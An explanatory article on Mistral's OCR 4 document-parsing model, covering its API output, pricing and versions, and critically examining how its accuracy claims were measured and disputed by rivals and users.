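# Mistral OCR 4: accuracy benchmarks and support for 170 languages

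## What Mistral OCR 4 does and how reading accuracy is measured

Optical character recognition, or OCR, turns an image of text into text that a computer can search, copy and edit. A scanned contract, for example, is stored as a grid of coloured dots, and an OCR program identifies the characters those dots form. Early OCR programs compared the shape of each character with stored patterns. Many newer ones use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes an image as input and produces text.

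Document parsing is OCR that also recovers the structure of a page, including which line is a heading, which column comes first, where a table starts, and which header each number belongs to. Correct text alone is often not enough. For example, a bank that loads ten years of annual reports into a database has little use for the number 30 without its row and year.

Mistral OCR 4 is a document-parsing model. The French AI company Mistral released it on 23 June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026). Mistral said the model supports 170 languages and beat every other system the company tested. Rival developers and users have questioned the figures, and much of the disagreement is about what the model returns for a page and what each kind of accuracy score measures.

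### From file to structured page

Developers use OCR 4 through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. According to Mistral's developer guide, *Document AI OCR processor*, the service accepts PDFs, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, OpenDocument text and most common image formats, with a limit of 50 MB and 1,000 pages per document. The developer's program can upload the file, provide a web link to it or include it in the request.

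Mistral OCR 4 returns its output as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, with one entry per page. Mistral's example is the first page of a machine-learning paper at 200 dots per inch (1,700 by 2,200 pixels). The main part of the entry is the page's text in Markdown, where "#" marks a heading and asterisks mark italics. Formulas are written in LaTeX, the typesetting code that mathematicians use.

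On request, OCR 4 also divides the page into blocks. Each block has a type, its text and a bounding box (the coordinates of the rectangle around it). In Mistral's sample, the block for the paper's title extends from 240 to 1,460 pixels from the left edge and from 180 to 260 pixels from the top. A figure, its caption, a paragraph, an equation, a list and the page footer follow in reading order. The model can assign thirteen types: body text, title, list, table, image, equation, caption, code, references, marginal text, header, footer and signature. A signature block contains the signer's name if the model can read it, and otherwise an empty string.

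Coordinates let a search tool highlight the exact paragraph behind a quotation, and block types let a compliance team look for contracts without a signature block. Mistral says bounding boxes were the feature its customers requested most. The older OCR 3 already put boxes around pictures, as a sample in the same API guide shows. OCR 4 extended them to paragraphs and other regions and added the block types.

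OCR 4 can also attach confidence scores, which are the model's estimates, from 0 to 1, of how likely its reading is to be right. At page level, a developer gets the average and lowest scores. At word level, each word gets a score, as do the Markdown symbols between words. This feature also predates OCR 4. The model's entry in Microsoft Azure's catalogue, *mistral-ocr-4-0*, dates confidence scores to improvements from the first quarter.

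The scores are meant to reduce human checking. Mistral's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a worked example for programmers, includes a short script that colours each word by its score: red below 60%, orange from 60% to 80%, yellow from 80% to 95%, and white above that. A clerk can then compare only the coloured words with the scan. The scheme works to the extent that low scores coincide with actual mistakes. A model can misread a digit and still give it a score of 99%, and the API guide has no figures on how often words with a given score are correct.

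The sample values aren't very informative either. In the guide's block example, the paper's title has an average score of 0.9982 and a minimum of 0.9921. But the title's box overlaps the figure's box, and the figure has the same coordinates as one that another sample in the guide places on the paper's second page. Someone at Mistral seems to have put the example together by hand to show the format.

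Several settings change the output for the same page, which matters when scoring it. Mistral wrote at the release that every request returns boxes, block types and confidence scores, but according to the API guide, developers have to turn on both the blocks and the scores. Page headers and footers stay in the main text unless the developer requests them separately. Tables can be returned within the page text as Markdown, or separately as Markdown or HTML. Unlike HTML, standard Markdown has no notation for cells that span several columns or rows, so a tester who picks Markdown for a financial table with two levels of headers may lose structure that the model had recovered.

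OCR 4 marks where pictures appear in the text and can return each region as an image. In Mistral's sample, the block for a figure contains no text. If the figure is a bar chart, OCR 4 has not converted the heights of the bars into numbers at this stage.

### Plain OCR and Document AI

Besides the plain OCR call, Mistral sells more options as Document AI. These use the same address and OCR step, but pass the result to another model. Mistral's *Annotations* describes two ways of doing this.

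One route processes images after OCR. The service sends each extracted image separately to a vision-language model, with a form the developer has designed. The form might have fields for the image type and a short description. In Mistral's example, the result for a figure with two scatter plots is a summary of what each axis measures and which AI model offers the best performance for its cost. Developers can also use this route to turn a chart into a table of numbers.

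The other route processes the whole document. The service sends the Markdown text and the first eight extracted images to a vision-language model, which fills in the developer's form, with fields such as supplier, invoice date and total. In its release post, Mistral identifies the model as mistral-small-2603, which is Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model from March 2026. The developer can add an instruction on how to interpret the document, and the service always returns the plain OCR result as well.

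If the finished form shows a wrong total, OCR 4 may have misread the page, or the later model may have copied the wrong number from a correct reading. Mistral says the later model receives text and cut-out pictures, not the full page, so it has little information for catching a misread digit in a paragraph. Document AI may also extract values from a chart that the plain OCR call would have left as a picture. A test result for "Mistral OCR" therefore means little unless the tester states which of the two products was used.

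### Prices, hosting and versions

Mistral charges $4 per 1,000 pages for plain OCR and $5 for Document AI. Plain OCR drops to $2 for customers who submit jobs in bulk and can wait for the results. Mistral's *Pricing* lists the same $4 and $5 rates for the newer version, OCR 4.1.

Older versions cost less. Mistral's *OCR* (2025), the model card for OCR 2, lists a plain price of $1 per 1,000 pages, and Mistral's *OCR 3* lists $2. The plain price has doubled twice in a little over a year, and OCR 4's bulk price now equals OCR 3's normal price. Both older versions cost $3 per 1,000 pages with annotations.

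Customers can use OCR 4 on Mistral's own platform or through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Enterprise customers can also arrange with Mistral to run it on their own machines, so that confidential documents stay on site. It comes in a single container, a software package with everything the program needs to run. OCR 4 is not an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Mistral marks its open models in its price list, but OCR 4.1 is not marked, and the model card for the previous version, OCR 4.0, labels it "Premier". Outside researchers can test the model through a paid service, but cannot inspect it or keep a copy for later comparison.

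That last restriction has already begun to matter, because the model behind the name has changed. Mistral's *Changelog* contains five OCR releases:

| Version | Name in the API | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral OCR | mistral-ocr-2503 | 6 March 2025 |
| OCR 2 | mistral-ocr-2505 | 22 May 2025 |
| OCR 3 | mistral-ocr-2512 | 18 December 2025 |
| OCR 4 (4.0) | mistral-ocr-4-0 | 23 June 2026 |
| OCR 4.1 | mistral-ocr-4-1 | 16 July 2026 |

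Mistral released OCR 4.1 as a public preview 23 days after OCR 4 and made it generally available on 31 August. On 29 September, Mistral deprecated version 4.0 and scheduled its retirement for the next day. The changelog lists no newer OCR model up to 22 October, and Mistral's *Models Overview* lists 4.1 as the latest.

It is hard to tell what changed between OCR 4.0 and 4.1. The only OCR change Mistral lists alongside 4.1 is that developers can now get confidence scores for each block, as well as for pages and words. The description in Mistral's model card, *OCR 4.1*, differs from the 4.0 description only on this point, and the card has no accuracy figure. The text recognition may be identical, but Mistral has moved all users to 4.1 and has not said that accuracy stayed the same, so a score for 4.1 may not apply to 4.0.

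Results reported for "Mistral OCR 4" may be for version 4.0 or 4.1. The API name "mistral-ocr-4" has pointed to 4.1 since 16 July, so a test run under that name on 10 July measured 4.0 and one run on 20 July measured 4.1. The accuracy figures in Mistral's release post date from June, so they belong to 4.0. Mistral has retired that version from its API, so outsiders can no longer repeat the measurements there, though copies may survive with customers who host the model themselves or in other companies' clouds.

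### Four ways to score a reading

Three common kinds of automatic score use a reference, which testers treat as the correct answer for a page, but they differ in what they count as a mistake. Human judges can compare outputs directly without a reference.

**Character error rate** is the oldest and simplest. The tester counts the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the system's output into the reference transcription, and divides by the length of the reference:

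character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ characters in the reference

Zero is perfect. The rate can exceed 100%, for instance when a model gets stuck and writes the same paragraph over and over.

Take this line from an invented invoice:

> Printed books, 40 copies, net 1,250.00, VAT 9.0%, total 1,362.50

The line has 64 characters, counting spaces. Suppose a system reads everything correctly except the tax rate, where it misses the decimal point and writes "90%". Inserting one character would correct the line, so the character error rate is 1 ÷ 64, or about 1.6%. If this were the only mistake on a page of 2,000 characters, the error rate would be 0.05%, even though the tax rate is ten times too high. An accountant would notice that 90% tax on 1,250.00 makes a total of 2,375.00, but a program that copies the rate into a database may not.

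If another system writes "9.0 %", with a space before the percent sign, that single-character error also scores 1.6%, though nobody would care. Character error rate treats every character alike. This makes it a poor measure for invoices, though it is sensible for a novel, where a missing letter hardly affects the reader.

A plain string comparison can also overstate errors. If a system reads every word of a two-column page correctly but returns the right-hand column first, the comparison finds hundreds of errors.

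**Pass rate** measures accuracy with a list of yes-or-no tests instead of a count of characters. For the invoice line, a tester might write five tests to check whether the output contains the right product, quantity, net amount, tax rate and total. The system that wrote "90%" passes four of the five, so its pass rate is 80%, even though the same mistake barely affected its character error rate. The public benchmark olmOCR-bench, on which Mistral claims the top result, uses tests of this kind.

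A pass rate depends heavily on which tests are included, and also on how strict they are. Without a test for the tax rate, the same faulty output would score 100%. A test that looks for the exact characters "9.0%" fails the harmless version with the extra space, unless the tester first removes such differences from both the output and the expected text. Two testers who use the same benchmark with different clean-up rules may therefore publish different scores for the same system.

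**Table-structure similarity** exists because a table can have every word right and still be wrong. Here is a small table as printed:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 410 | 455 |
| Refunds | | 30 |

And here is a system's output:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 410 | 455 |
| Refunds | 30 | |

The refunds have moved to the wrong year, but a comparison of the text alone finds no errors because both versions contain the same words and numbers in the same order when read from left to right and top to bottom.

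To catch this, a tester has to compare the tables as structures. A common method, tree edit distance similarity, treats a table as a tree that branches into rows, which branch into cells. Adding or removing a cell counts as 1, and changing the text in a cell counts as between 0 and 1, depending on how much of it differs. The method finds the smallest total needed to turn one tree into the other, divides it by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1.

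The example has 13 nodes: the table, three rows and nine cells. Two cells are wrong, because one has text but should be empty and the other is empty but should have text. The similarity is therefore 1 − 2/13, or about 0.85. In a table of 20 rows and six columns, the same mistake would leave a score of about 0.99, so large tables can have a high average score even when some numbers are badly misplaced. Some testers use a variant that ignores the text in the cells and compares only the grid. It gives the faulty table a perfect 1 because both tables have three rows of three cells.

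Real tables are harder. One that OCR 3 extracted for Mistral's API guide has eleven columns of numbers under two rows of headers. The upper row lists six methods, most of which span two columns, and the lower row separates results before and after an adjustment. A reader needs both headers to interpret a number. In one row, the value 7.14 is under a single header with three blank cells around it. The printed table may look like that, or the number may have been centred across four columns and applied to all of them. One has to check the original page to find out.

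**Human win rate** is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which people prefer one system's output to another's. Mistral's headline figure for OCR 4 is an average win rate of 72%. Mistral collected more than 600 documents in over 12 languages from outside suppliers. For each document, independent annotators ranked OCR 4's output against each competitor's without knowing which system had produced which.

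Human judges can recognise two correct ways of writing the same formula, and they do not penalise an extra space as if it were a wrong digit. But a win rate only compares systems. It does not show how many errors a system makes, and a system can win most of its comparisons while making serious mistakes if its rivals look worse. The result also depends on how closely the judges read. They can see a jumbled layout at a glance, but they will notice a missing decimal point only if they check each figure against the original. A judge in a hurry may well prefer a neat table that gives a 9.0% tax rate as 90% to an untidy paragraph that gives the correct rate.

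## Mistral's case that OCR 4 is the most accurate

Mistral AI bases its claim to have the most accurate system on four results for version 4.0, published in its 23 June release post, *Mistral OCR 4*.

| Test | Result | What the test consists of | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | 72% average win rate | More than 600 documents in over 12 languages, judged in pairs | No |
| olmOCR-bench | 85.20 | 7,010 pass-or-fail tests on about 1,400 PDF pages | Yes |
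| OmniDocBench | 93.07 | Parsed pages compared with annotated references for text, tables, formulas and reading order | Yes |
| Crawl Multilingual | .98 | Mistral's internal test, with eight groups of languages | No |

The two scores are on different scales, so OCR 4's 93.07 on OmniDocBench doesn't show that it reads those pages more accurately than olmOCR-bench's. Each score is useful only for comparing OCR 4 with other systems on the same test. Mistral's list of highlights claims first place on olmOCR-bench and omits OmniDocBench.

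The results are more persuasive together because the tests have different weaknesses. Anyone can download the two public benchmarks to check a score, but Mistral says their scoring rules reject some correct answers, particularly in mathematics and multi-column text. Human judges don't apply those rules, and a quirk of olmOCR-bench that raised OCR 4's score wouldn't make people prefer its output on commercial documents. Crawl Multilingual covers more languages, and Mistral says OCR 4 leads in all eight language groups.

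Mistral also cites size in OCR 4's favour, describing it as a small, focused model. The catalogue entry on Microsoft Azure says it "outperforms bulkier alternatives without sacrificing accuracy". Buyers usually expect a more accurate model to be larger and slower, so a small one that also reads better would be unusually attractive. The same entry calls the model the fastest in its category and lists cursive handwriting, crowded forms, skewed or low-resolution scans and tables with merged cells among its strengths, but it gives no measurements for any of these claims. Microsoft sells access to the model, so the entry is advertising and adds no evidence to the four results.

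### The rivals and who ran them

Mistral compared OCR 4 with AI models built for OCR, frontier general-purpose models (the large models behind chatbots, which can also read images), document services for large companies, and its own OCR 3. The post gives the rivals' names and scores only in chart images, not in text that a reader could copy or search.

In the discussion of meetpateltech's *Mistral OCR 4*, a link to the release post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, users noted that Mistral's charts include GPT and Gemini models but none of Anthropic's Claude models. Another user pointed out that Google's Vision OCR, a cheaper text-recognition service, is missing too. Mistral claims that OCR 4 beat every system Mistral tested, but this doesn't show how it would compare with other systems.

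Mistral also produced all the competitors' scores itself, as The Next Web reported. A single tester can put every system through the same steps, whereas developers who publish their own scores may use different image sizes, prompts and clean-up rules, so differences between their scores may reflect those settings as much as the models. But Mistral knows how to get the best results from its own model and may not know how to do so for the others. A rival that needs a particular prompt to return tables properly will do badly without it, and an outsider can't tell from the final score whether the cause was the missing prompt or poor reading.

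Mistral calls its benchmark scores "directional", meaning roughly that they indicate which model is ahead but don't measure the gap precisely. That is a sensible way to treat a ten-point lead, but it helps less with a narrow lead, which a small change in settings could reverse. First place on olmOCR-bench is in dispute by such a narrow margin. The developer of Chandra 2, a rival model, reports a score of 85.9 for it, which is 0.7 points above OCR 4.

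### The blind comparison

Mistral added the human test because automatic scoring can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In LaTeX, for instance, the commands "\frac" and "\over" can produce the same printed fraction from very different strings. When Mistral audited benchmark errors, it found correct readings that had failed a test. A human judge can accept such readings.

Mistral chose documents from outside vendors to represent real use in industry. According to Mistral, annotators ranked the outputs blind and preferred OCR 4 to each of the other systems tested on a majority of documents.

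Several of these choices make the result more credible. Hiding the names prevents annotators from favouring a brand or pleasing the client. Using outside annotators means the judges aren't Mistral's engineers, who know their model's typical output. Documents from vendors are also less likely than pages from a popular public benchmark to be in a model's training data, though Mistral doesn't say whether it buys training data from the same vendors.

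However, the blinding has a limit, because OCR 4 was in every comparison and OCR systems have recognisable styles. Their output may differ in whether tables are in HTML or Markdown and whether page footers are kept. After fifty documents, an attentive annotator could probably recognise the recurring system, even without knowing its name. This would matter only if annotators started to treat the familiar style as the standard.

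Human judges' tolerance can also lead them to reward errors. Suppose a contract contains a misspelt surname and one system silently corrects it. A human judge may prefer the corrected page because it looks better, but it is a worse transcription, and the original spelling could matter in a legal dispute. String matching would catch the change.

The Next Web thought the 72% looked firmer than the benchmark scores because humans had judged real documents. Human judging does avoid the benchmarks' scoring errors, but Mistral presumably generated the outputs the annotators compared, so the result still depends on how well it set up the competing systems. If it ran one with unsuitable settings, the annotators would have seen a poor page and correctly preferred OCR 4's.

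Mistral left out several details that researchers normally report for a test like this, including the number of annotators, how many judged each document, how often they agreed, the results by language and what the annotators saw on their screens. The display matters because annotators can check the numbers if they see the original page beside two neatly formatted versions, but will mostly compare layout if they see two columns of raw Markdown.

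The treatment of ties is another gap, and it can change the meaning of the headline figure considerably. On a clean printed letter, two good systems may return exactly the same text. Suppose annotators compare OCR 4 with one rival on 100 documents. At least three different outcomes would give a win rate of 72%:

| How the tester treats ties | OCR 4 better | Tie | Rival better | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
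| Annotators must choose a winner | 72 | 0 | 28 | 72 ÷ 100 |
| A tie counts as half a win | 60 | 24 | 16 | (60 + 12) ÷ 100 |
| The tester leaves ties out | 54 | 25 | 21 | 54 ÷ 75 |

OCR 4's output might have been better on 72 documents out of 100, or on only 54. If it was 72, some of those might have been random choices between identical outputs, because the annotators had to pick one.

Other testers do publish these numbers. In *ocr-board-historical-v0*, davanstrien ranked nine OCR models in head-to-head comparisons on about 335 pages and listed each model's wins, losses, ties and failed outputs, with an uncertainty range for each rating. One model had 227 ties. The highest win rate was 65%, the most wins about 1,500 and the fewest losses 611. If these three figures belong to the same model, as seems likely, leaving out ties would raise its win rate by six points, to about 71%, with no change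 in how well it reads.

### How precise the 72% is

Any test on a sample of documents involves luck, because another 600 documents would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians usually describe this with a 95% margin of error. For a win rate p measured on n documents, with no ties, it is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a single rival, a 72% win rate on 600 documents has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 600), or about 3.6 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of 68% to 76%. If the two systems were equally good, OCR 4 would win about 300 of the 600 comparisons and would rarely win more than 324 by chance. A 72% win rate means 432 wins, which is too many to be explained by luck in the choice of documents.

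The result is much less certain for individual languages. If Mistral divided 600 documents equally among 12 languages, each would have 50. A 72% win rate on 50 documents has a margin of error of about 12 points, or a range of 60% to 84%. OCR 4 would need to win at least 33 of the 50 to rule out an even match by the usual statistical standard.

An unequal split would make the margin larger for some languages. If half the documents were in English, the other 11 languages would share 300, or about 27 each, and their margin would grow to 17 points. A company that wants to process Polish invoices couldn't learn much about Polish from such a small sample, even if Mistral published the result.

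The formula assumes that the documents are independent. Documents from a vendor often come in batches, and ten invoices on the same template tend to produce the same winner. Suppose the 600 documents came in 60 batches of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.2 between the results in a batch. The margin for one rival would then rise from 3.6 to about 6 points, the same as for a sample of 214 independent documents. A lead of 72% to 28% would still be clear, but a narrow lead over a strong rival might not be.

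Adding more rivals doesn't fully solve the problem either. With five rivals, annotators would make 3,000 comparisons, and the formula would give a margin of only 1.6 points for the average. But those comparisons would involve the same 600 outputs from OCR 4. If OCR 4 misreads a faded scan, it may lose to all five rivals on that document. The true margin for the average is probably between 1.6 and 3.6 points, before allowing for batches.

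### What an average can hide

The average matters less to a buyer than the result against the best alternative. If OCR 4 won 92%, 88%, 74%, 54% and 52% of comparisons against five rivals, it would average 72% and be ahead of every system, as Mistral reported. But on 600 documents, a 52% win rate has a margin of error of four points, so the last rival may be just as good or slightly better. OCR 4 might instead have won 72% of comparisons against each rival, which would be a far stronger result with the same average.

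The average also depends on which rivals are included. If Mistral added a sixth, very weak system to this imaginary test and OCR 4 beat it 95% of the time, the average would rise to 76%. If Mistral instead removed the strongest of the original five, the average would rise to 77%. Mistral also compared OCR 4 with its own OCR 3. If the human test included OCR 3, part of the 72% reflects progress over an older product that Mistral's customers were already replacing.

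An average over languages can also hide weak results in some of them. If OCR 4 won 78% of comparisons in ten languages and 42% in two others, with equal numbers of documents in each, its average would still be 72%. Users of those two languages would be better off with a competitor. There is no evidence that this happened, but results by language would show whether it did.

The Decoder's *Mistral's new OCR model beats competitors in 72 percent of blind test* reports that reviewers preferred OCR 4's results over those of competing models 72% of the time, which makes the figure sound simpler than it is. The figure is an average over pairs, so it doesn't show that OCR 4 gave the best reading of 72% of the documents, though a reader could easily take it that way. Suppose again that there are five rivals, and that on every document at least one of them does better than OCR 4, though seldom the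 same one. OCR 4 could still win 72% of all comparisons, and beat each rival on most documents, without producing the best output for any document. This is an extreme case, and the real share of documents on which OCR 4 came first could be anywhere from zero to 72%.

Mistral had published a similar number six months earlier. TechDefused's *Mistral AI launches OCR 3 in next leg of expansion* reported that in December 2025 the company claimed a 74% overall win rate for OCR 3 over OCR 2 on forms, scanned documents, complex tables and handwriting. The Decoder's *Mistral OCR 3 promises better, cheaper document analysis* also attributed the figure to Mistral.

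The 74% and 72% win rates don't show whether OCR 3 or OCR 4 was the larger advance, because they come from different comparisons. The 74% is OCR 3's win rate against OCR 2 on kinds of document that Mistral had singled out as OCR 3's strengths. The 72% is OCR 4's average against several rivals on a broader collection. Comparing the two advances would require OCR 4's win rate against OCR 3 alone on the same documents as before, but the text of the release post has no separate figure for OCR 3, and a Hacker News user noted that Mistral had used other benchmarks for the earlier release. If that win rate were also 72%, a standard model of paired contests would predict that OCR 4 beats OCR 2 about 88% of the time. (Multiplying odds of 72 to 28, about 2.6 to 1, by odds of 74 to 26, about 2.8 to 1, gives 7.3 to 1.)

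### What customers reported

Mistral supported its measurements with statements from customers. The most specific comes from Aidan Donohue, an engineer at Rogo, which makes AI software for financial research. Rogo compared OCR 4 with leading "agentic" document parsers, which typically send a page through several rounds of AI processing and checking. Donohue said OCR 4 matched their accuracy on a set of financial questions about documents full of charts and figures, while costing roughly 8 times less and returning results roughly 17 times faster.

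The savings are large if they hold up elsewhere. At OCR 4's list price of $4 per 1,000 pages, processing a million pages would cost $4,000, compared with about $32,000 for an alternative priced eight times as high. OCR 4 would take two seconds to process a page that takes the slower system 34 seconds.

Rogo found that OCR 4 did as well as the agentic parsers for less money, though, which doesn't show that it is more accurate. The test also measured accuracy indirectly. In a question-answering test, a language model normally answers questions from the parsed text and the tester counts the correct answers, so a misread number doesn't affect the score unless a question is about it. Donohue gave no scores and didn't name the other parsers. It is also unclear whether Rogo used plain OCR or Document AI, a choice that can make a big difference with charts.

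The Next Web summarised the result as similar accuracy to Rogo's old provider. Donohue makes a broader claim about the leading agentic parsers, but doesn't name them, so it is hard to know how strong the competition was.

The other customer, Anaqua, manages patent and trademark filings. It said OCR 4 was about four times faster per page than its previous tool, according to The Next Web. Anaqua uses the model for docketing, which means recording the deadlines in letters from patent offices. Speed matters because the volume is high and a client can lose its rights if a deadline is missed. A misread date can lead to the same loss, and a speed comparison doesn't measure how often that happens.

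Mistral chose both statements for an announcement meant to sell the product. A customer who had tried OCR 4 and gone back to another system wouldn't appear there, so the statements can't show how typical these experiences are. Still, at least two companies found the model good enough to endorse publicly for demanding work. Mistral advises against relying on OCR 4 for high-stakes financial decisions or legal judgement, so someone at each company still has to check the important results.

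A few early users praised OCR 4 without being asked by Mistral. In the discussion that meetpateltech started, one user shared another's low opinion of the earlier models but saw real improvements over the December version after trying OCR 4 on a few samples. A second user tried it on magazine scans, whose irregular layouts are hard to put in order, and was generally impressed with how it pieced the text together and cropped the pictures, but had compared it only with the scanner's own software.

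## Why rival developers and users doubted the figures

Vik Paruchuri, whose company Datalab makes the rival model Chandra 2, made the most specific objection. He said Mistral showed a much lower olmOCR-bench score for Chandra 2 than the model's public code produces. He also said Mistral left out Infinity Parser, whose developers report a score of 87.6%, above OCR 4's 85.20.

Datalab sells a document-parsing service, so Paruchuri, like Mistral, has a commercial interest in the dispute. But outsiders can check the complaint about Chandra 2. Datalab offers the whole model as a 10.6 GB download on its *chandra-ocr-2* page on the sharing site Hugging Face, so anyone with a suitable graphics card can run it on the public benchmark and see whose figure is closer. Mistral's score for Chandra 2 is harder to reproduce, because the text of the release post doesn't give the image size, prompt or clean-up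 rules Mistral used for competitors.

Datalab's figure was public well before OCR 4 came out. CodeSOTA's *Chandra 2*, an entry on a site that tracks benchmark results, dates a score of 85.9% to 16 March 2026. Paruchuri lowered it to 85.8% around late June. OsGo's *chandra-ocr-2*, a copy of the revised model card, gives a margin of ±0.8 points and labels the score as Datalab's own, so it is a developer's result for its own model, as is Mistral's 85.20.

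### How a competitor's score can come out too low

Mistral AI ran all the competitors' tests itself, and could have got Chandra 2's score badly wrong without meaning to mislead. In Datalab's example code, for instance, a separate function converts Chandra 2's raw output to Markdown. A tester who skipped that step could fail the model on pages it had read correctly.

Headers and footers are another possible cause. olmOCR-bench requires systems to leave them out, and Mistral says it stripped them from its own output before scoring. The post doesn't say whether Mistral did the same for the other systems. Skipping this step could lower a system's score a lot. Chandra 2's overall score on Datalab's card is the plain average of eight categories, including one for headers and footers, where it passed 91.4% of the tests. If it had failed all of those tests because nobody removed the headers and footers,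 its overall score would have dropped from 85.8 to 74.4 with no change in how well it reads text.

Preparation alone can produce a gap of ten points or more, but there is no evidence that Mistral made either mistake.

*The Benchmark Creator Is Almost Always on the Podium*, a blog post by the PDF software company Artifex, lists "configuration asymmetry" among the reasons that developers tend to rank near the top of benchmarks they publish. The same problem can arise when a developer runs its rivals on somebody else's benchmark. A Hacker News user said that Google's Gemini subscription app apparently passes documents to an older OCR tool and gives poor results, while the same model does much better through the API.

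If Mistral did run Chandra 2 badly, it probably used the same set-up wherever else it tested the model, possibly including the blind comparison.

### The models Mistral left out

Mistral could have known about Infinity Parser. CodeSOTA's *Infinity-Parser2-Pro* dates the 87.6% score to 11 May 2026, six weeks before OCR 4's release. In the detailed part of its post, Mistral claims the top olmOCR-bench score only among the models it tested, but in the highlights at the top, it claims the top overall score without that condition. Paruchuri's objection is fair when applied to the highlights, which more people will read.

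Datalab has the same weakness, though. It still describes Chandra 2's 85.8% as state of the art in its revised card, and the comparison table has no entry for Infinity Parser. The only Mistral entry is an older "Mistral OCR API", which scored 72.0.

The 87.6% also warrants some caution. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers, the INF Team, repeatedly ran the model on a fixed set of benchmarks, noted the kinds of page it failed on, and collected new training documents of those kinds until the scores stopped rising. They kept the test pages out of the training data, so this isn't cheating. But if olmOCR-bench was one of those benchmarks, the model may do better on it than on a company's own files.

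Mistral had faced the same complaint six months earlier. In the Hacker News discussion *Mistral OCR 3*, a user quoted a tweet that accused Mistral of picking weak competitors and suggested six others, including Chandra, olmOCR and PaddleOCR. By June, Mistral had added a version of Chandra to its charts, and the argument with Paruchuri was about how well Mistral had run it.

The text of Mistral's post doesn't explain why Claude models were missing from the comparison, and Hacker News users disagreed about how good the models are. One user, who tests vision models for software that turns screenshots into code, said Claude had been significantly worse than GPT and Gemini until the recent Claude Fable. Another had run Claude Opus 4.8 on thousands of business documents and found it very good, though expensive. A third said the same model got about 20% of the dates wrong on photographed receipts.

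These anecdotes involve different tasks, but they don't suggest that Claude was too weak to include. Pulse, which sells a competing parser, later scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.5% on its own table benchmark, about level with GPT-5.4 and ahead of Gemini 3.1. A Claude model would have been a reasonable addition.

The case for adding Google's Vision OCR, which costs $1.50 per 1,000 pages, is weaker. One user pointed out that it extracts only text, and that Google's services for recognising headings and body text cost about $10. Vision OCR would therefore do badly on tests of tables and reading order, so including it would have made OCR 4 look better. Vision OCR would still be a useful comparison for someone who only needs searchable text. Another user noted that traditional OCR doesn't invent sentences, translate a passage unasked or rewrite a paragraph to sound more suitable. Those errors can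 be harder to spot than a garbled word.

### Charts and private tests

Users also disliked Mistral's charts. In a copy of the Hacker News discussion, one wrote that the vertical axes start at 50 and 95, which can mislead. Another asked, "Why the chart crimes?!" On an axis that starts at 95, for example, a hypothetical score of 98% would get a bar three times as tall as one of 96%.

Zooming in on the top of the scale has some justification, because a system that scores 96% makes twice as many errors as one that scores 98%. But readers compare bars by their length, and a chart with dots would show the same detail without the exaggeration. Mistral's choice also fits poorly with its own advice to treat the scores as directional, since there is little reason to magnify a gap of one or two points that may not mean much.

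A more hostile commenter, themanmaran, was reluctant to test another Mistral OCR model, saying the earlier ones had performed worse than nearly everything else on the market. As evidence, themanmaran linked to a benchmark by OmniAI, which sells document-extraction software, and appears to have helped run that benchmark. The commenter also accused Mistral of dismissing the public benchmarks as flawed so that it could lead with figures from an internal one.

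Mistral's page only partly supports that accusation. The highlights include the 72% human win rate and the public olmOCR-bench score, while the .98 on the internal Crawl Multilingual test appears further down. But Mistral lists five kinds of scoring error in the public benchmarks and none in Crawl Multilingual. The private test may have fewer errors, but nobody outside the company can check.

Mistral changed benchmarks after OCR 3, so customers who bought that model for its advertised results on handwriting or tables can't compare those figures across versions. A decline in one area is therefore more likely to go unnoticed.

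### Tests of earlier versions

Competitors had challenged Mistral's figures since its first OCR model. Mistral reported 94.9% accuracy for that model on an internal dataset, against 88.49% for Google's Gemini 2.0. Reducto's *Mistral OCR vs. Gemini Flash 2.0* described a "meaningful discrepancy" between that score and the model's performance on Reducto's own data. Reducto's test has the same problem as Mistral's, because each company sells document-parsing products and chose its own test documents.

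Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, who published *DISCO* in March 2026, had less at stake. They work in an AI group at Parexel, which runs clinical trials for drug companies. *DISCO* covers OCR services and general vision-language models, and separates reading a document from answering questions about it, which helps to locate failures. A wrong answer probably comes from the reading step if the correct answer is missing from the extracted text, and from the later model if it is there.

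The study compares OCR 3 with OCR 2 on three datasets: DocVQA (scanned forms and letters), InfographicVQA (infographics) and DUDE (varied multi-page documents). The researchers checked how often the correct answer appeared in each system's extracted text, then gave that text to GPT-5 mini and checked how often its reply contained the answer. The replies below are for a prompt tailored to the task.

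| Dataset | Questions | Answer in text, OCR 2 | Answer in text, OCR 3 | Correct reply, OCR 2 | Correct reply, OCR 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 500 | 84.8% | 61.5% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| InfographicVQA | 500 | 35.7% | 32.1% | 36.8% | 34.5% |
| DUDE | 404 | 46.8% | 39.1% | 56.2% | 57.9% |

Benkirane and colleagues concluded that OCR 3 was a clear regression and advised users to stay with OCR 2. The DocVQA result strongly supports them, since OCR 3 was behind by more than 20 points on both measures and the researchers put the margin of error for a single score at about 4 points.

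The results on the other datasets are much less clear. The 3.6-point drop on infographics could be chance. On DUDE, OCR 3's text contained fewer of the answers, but GPT-5 mini did about equally well with either version. This may be because OCR 3 wrote some answers in a different form, which an exact text match would miss but a language model would recognize. So the claim that OCR 3 was worse on every dataset holds for the extracted text, but not for the final replies.

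The study is also narrower on this point than its conclusion suggests. Its separate tests of handwriting, photographed signs and medical prescriptions used OCR 2, not OCR 3, although Mistral had singled out handwriting as a strength of the newer model. The paper also has some inconsistent numbers, giving the DocVQA score of Microsoft's Azure service, with the same type of prompt, as both 87.6% and 84.6%. Neither problem comes close to explaining a gap of 20 points.

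The low scores might be due to a fault in how the researchers collected the output. OCR 3's main text can omit tables, page headers and anything in a region cropped as a picture. If the researchers collected only that text, they would have missed answers in those parts even if the model could read them. The scores don't distinguish these omissions from misreading.

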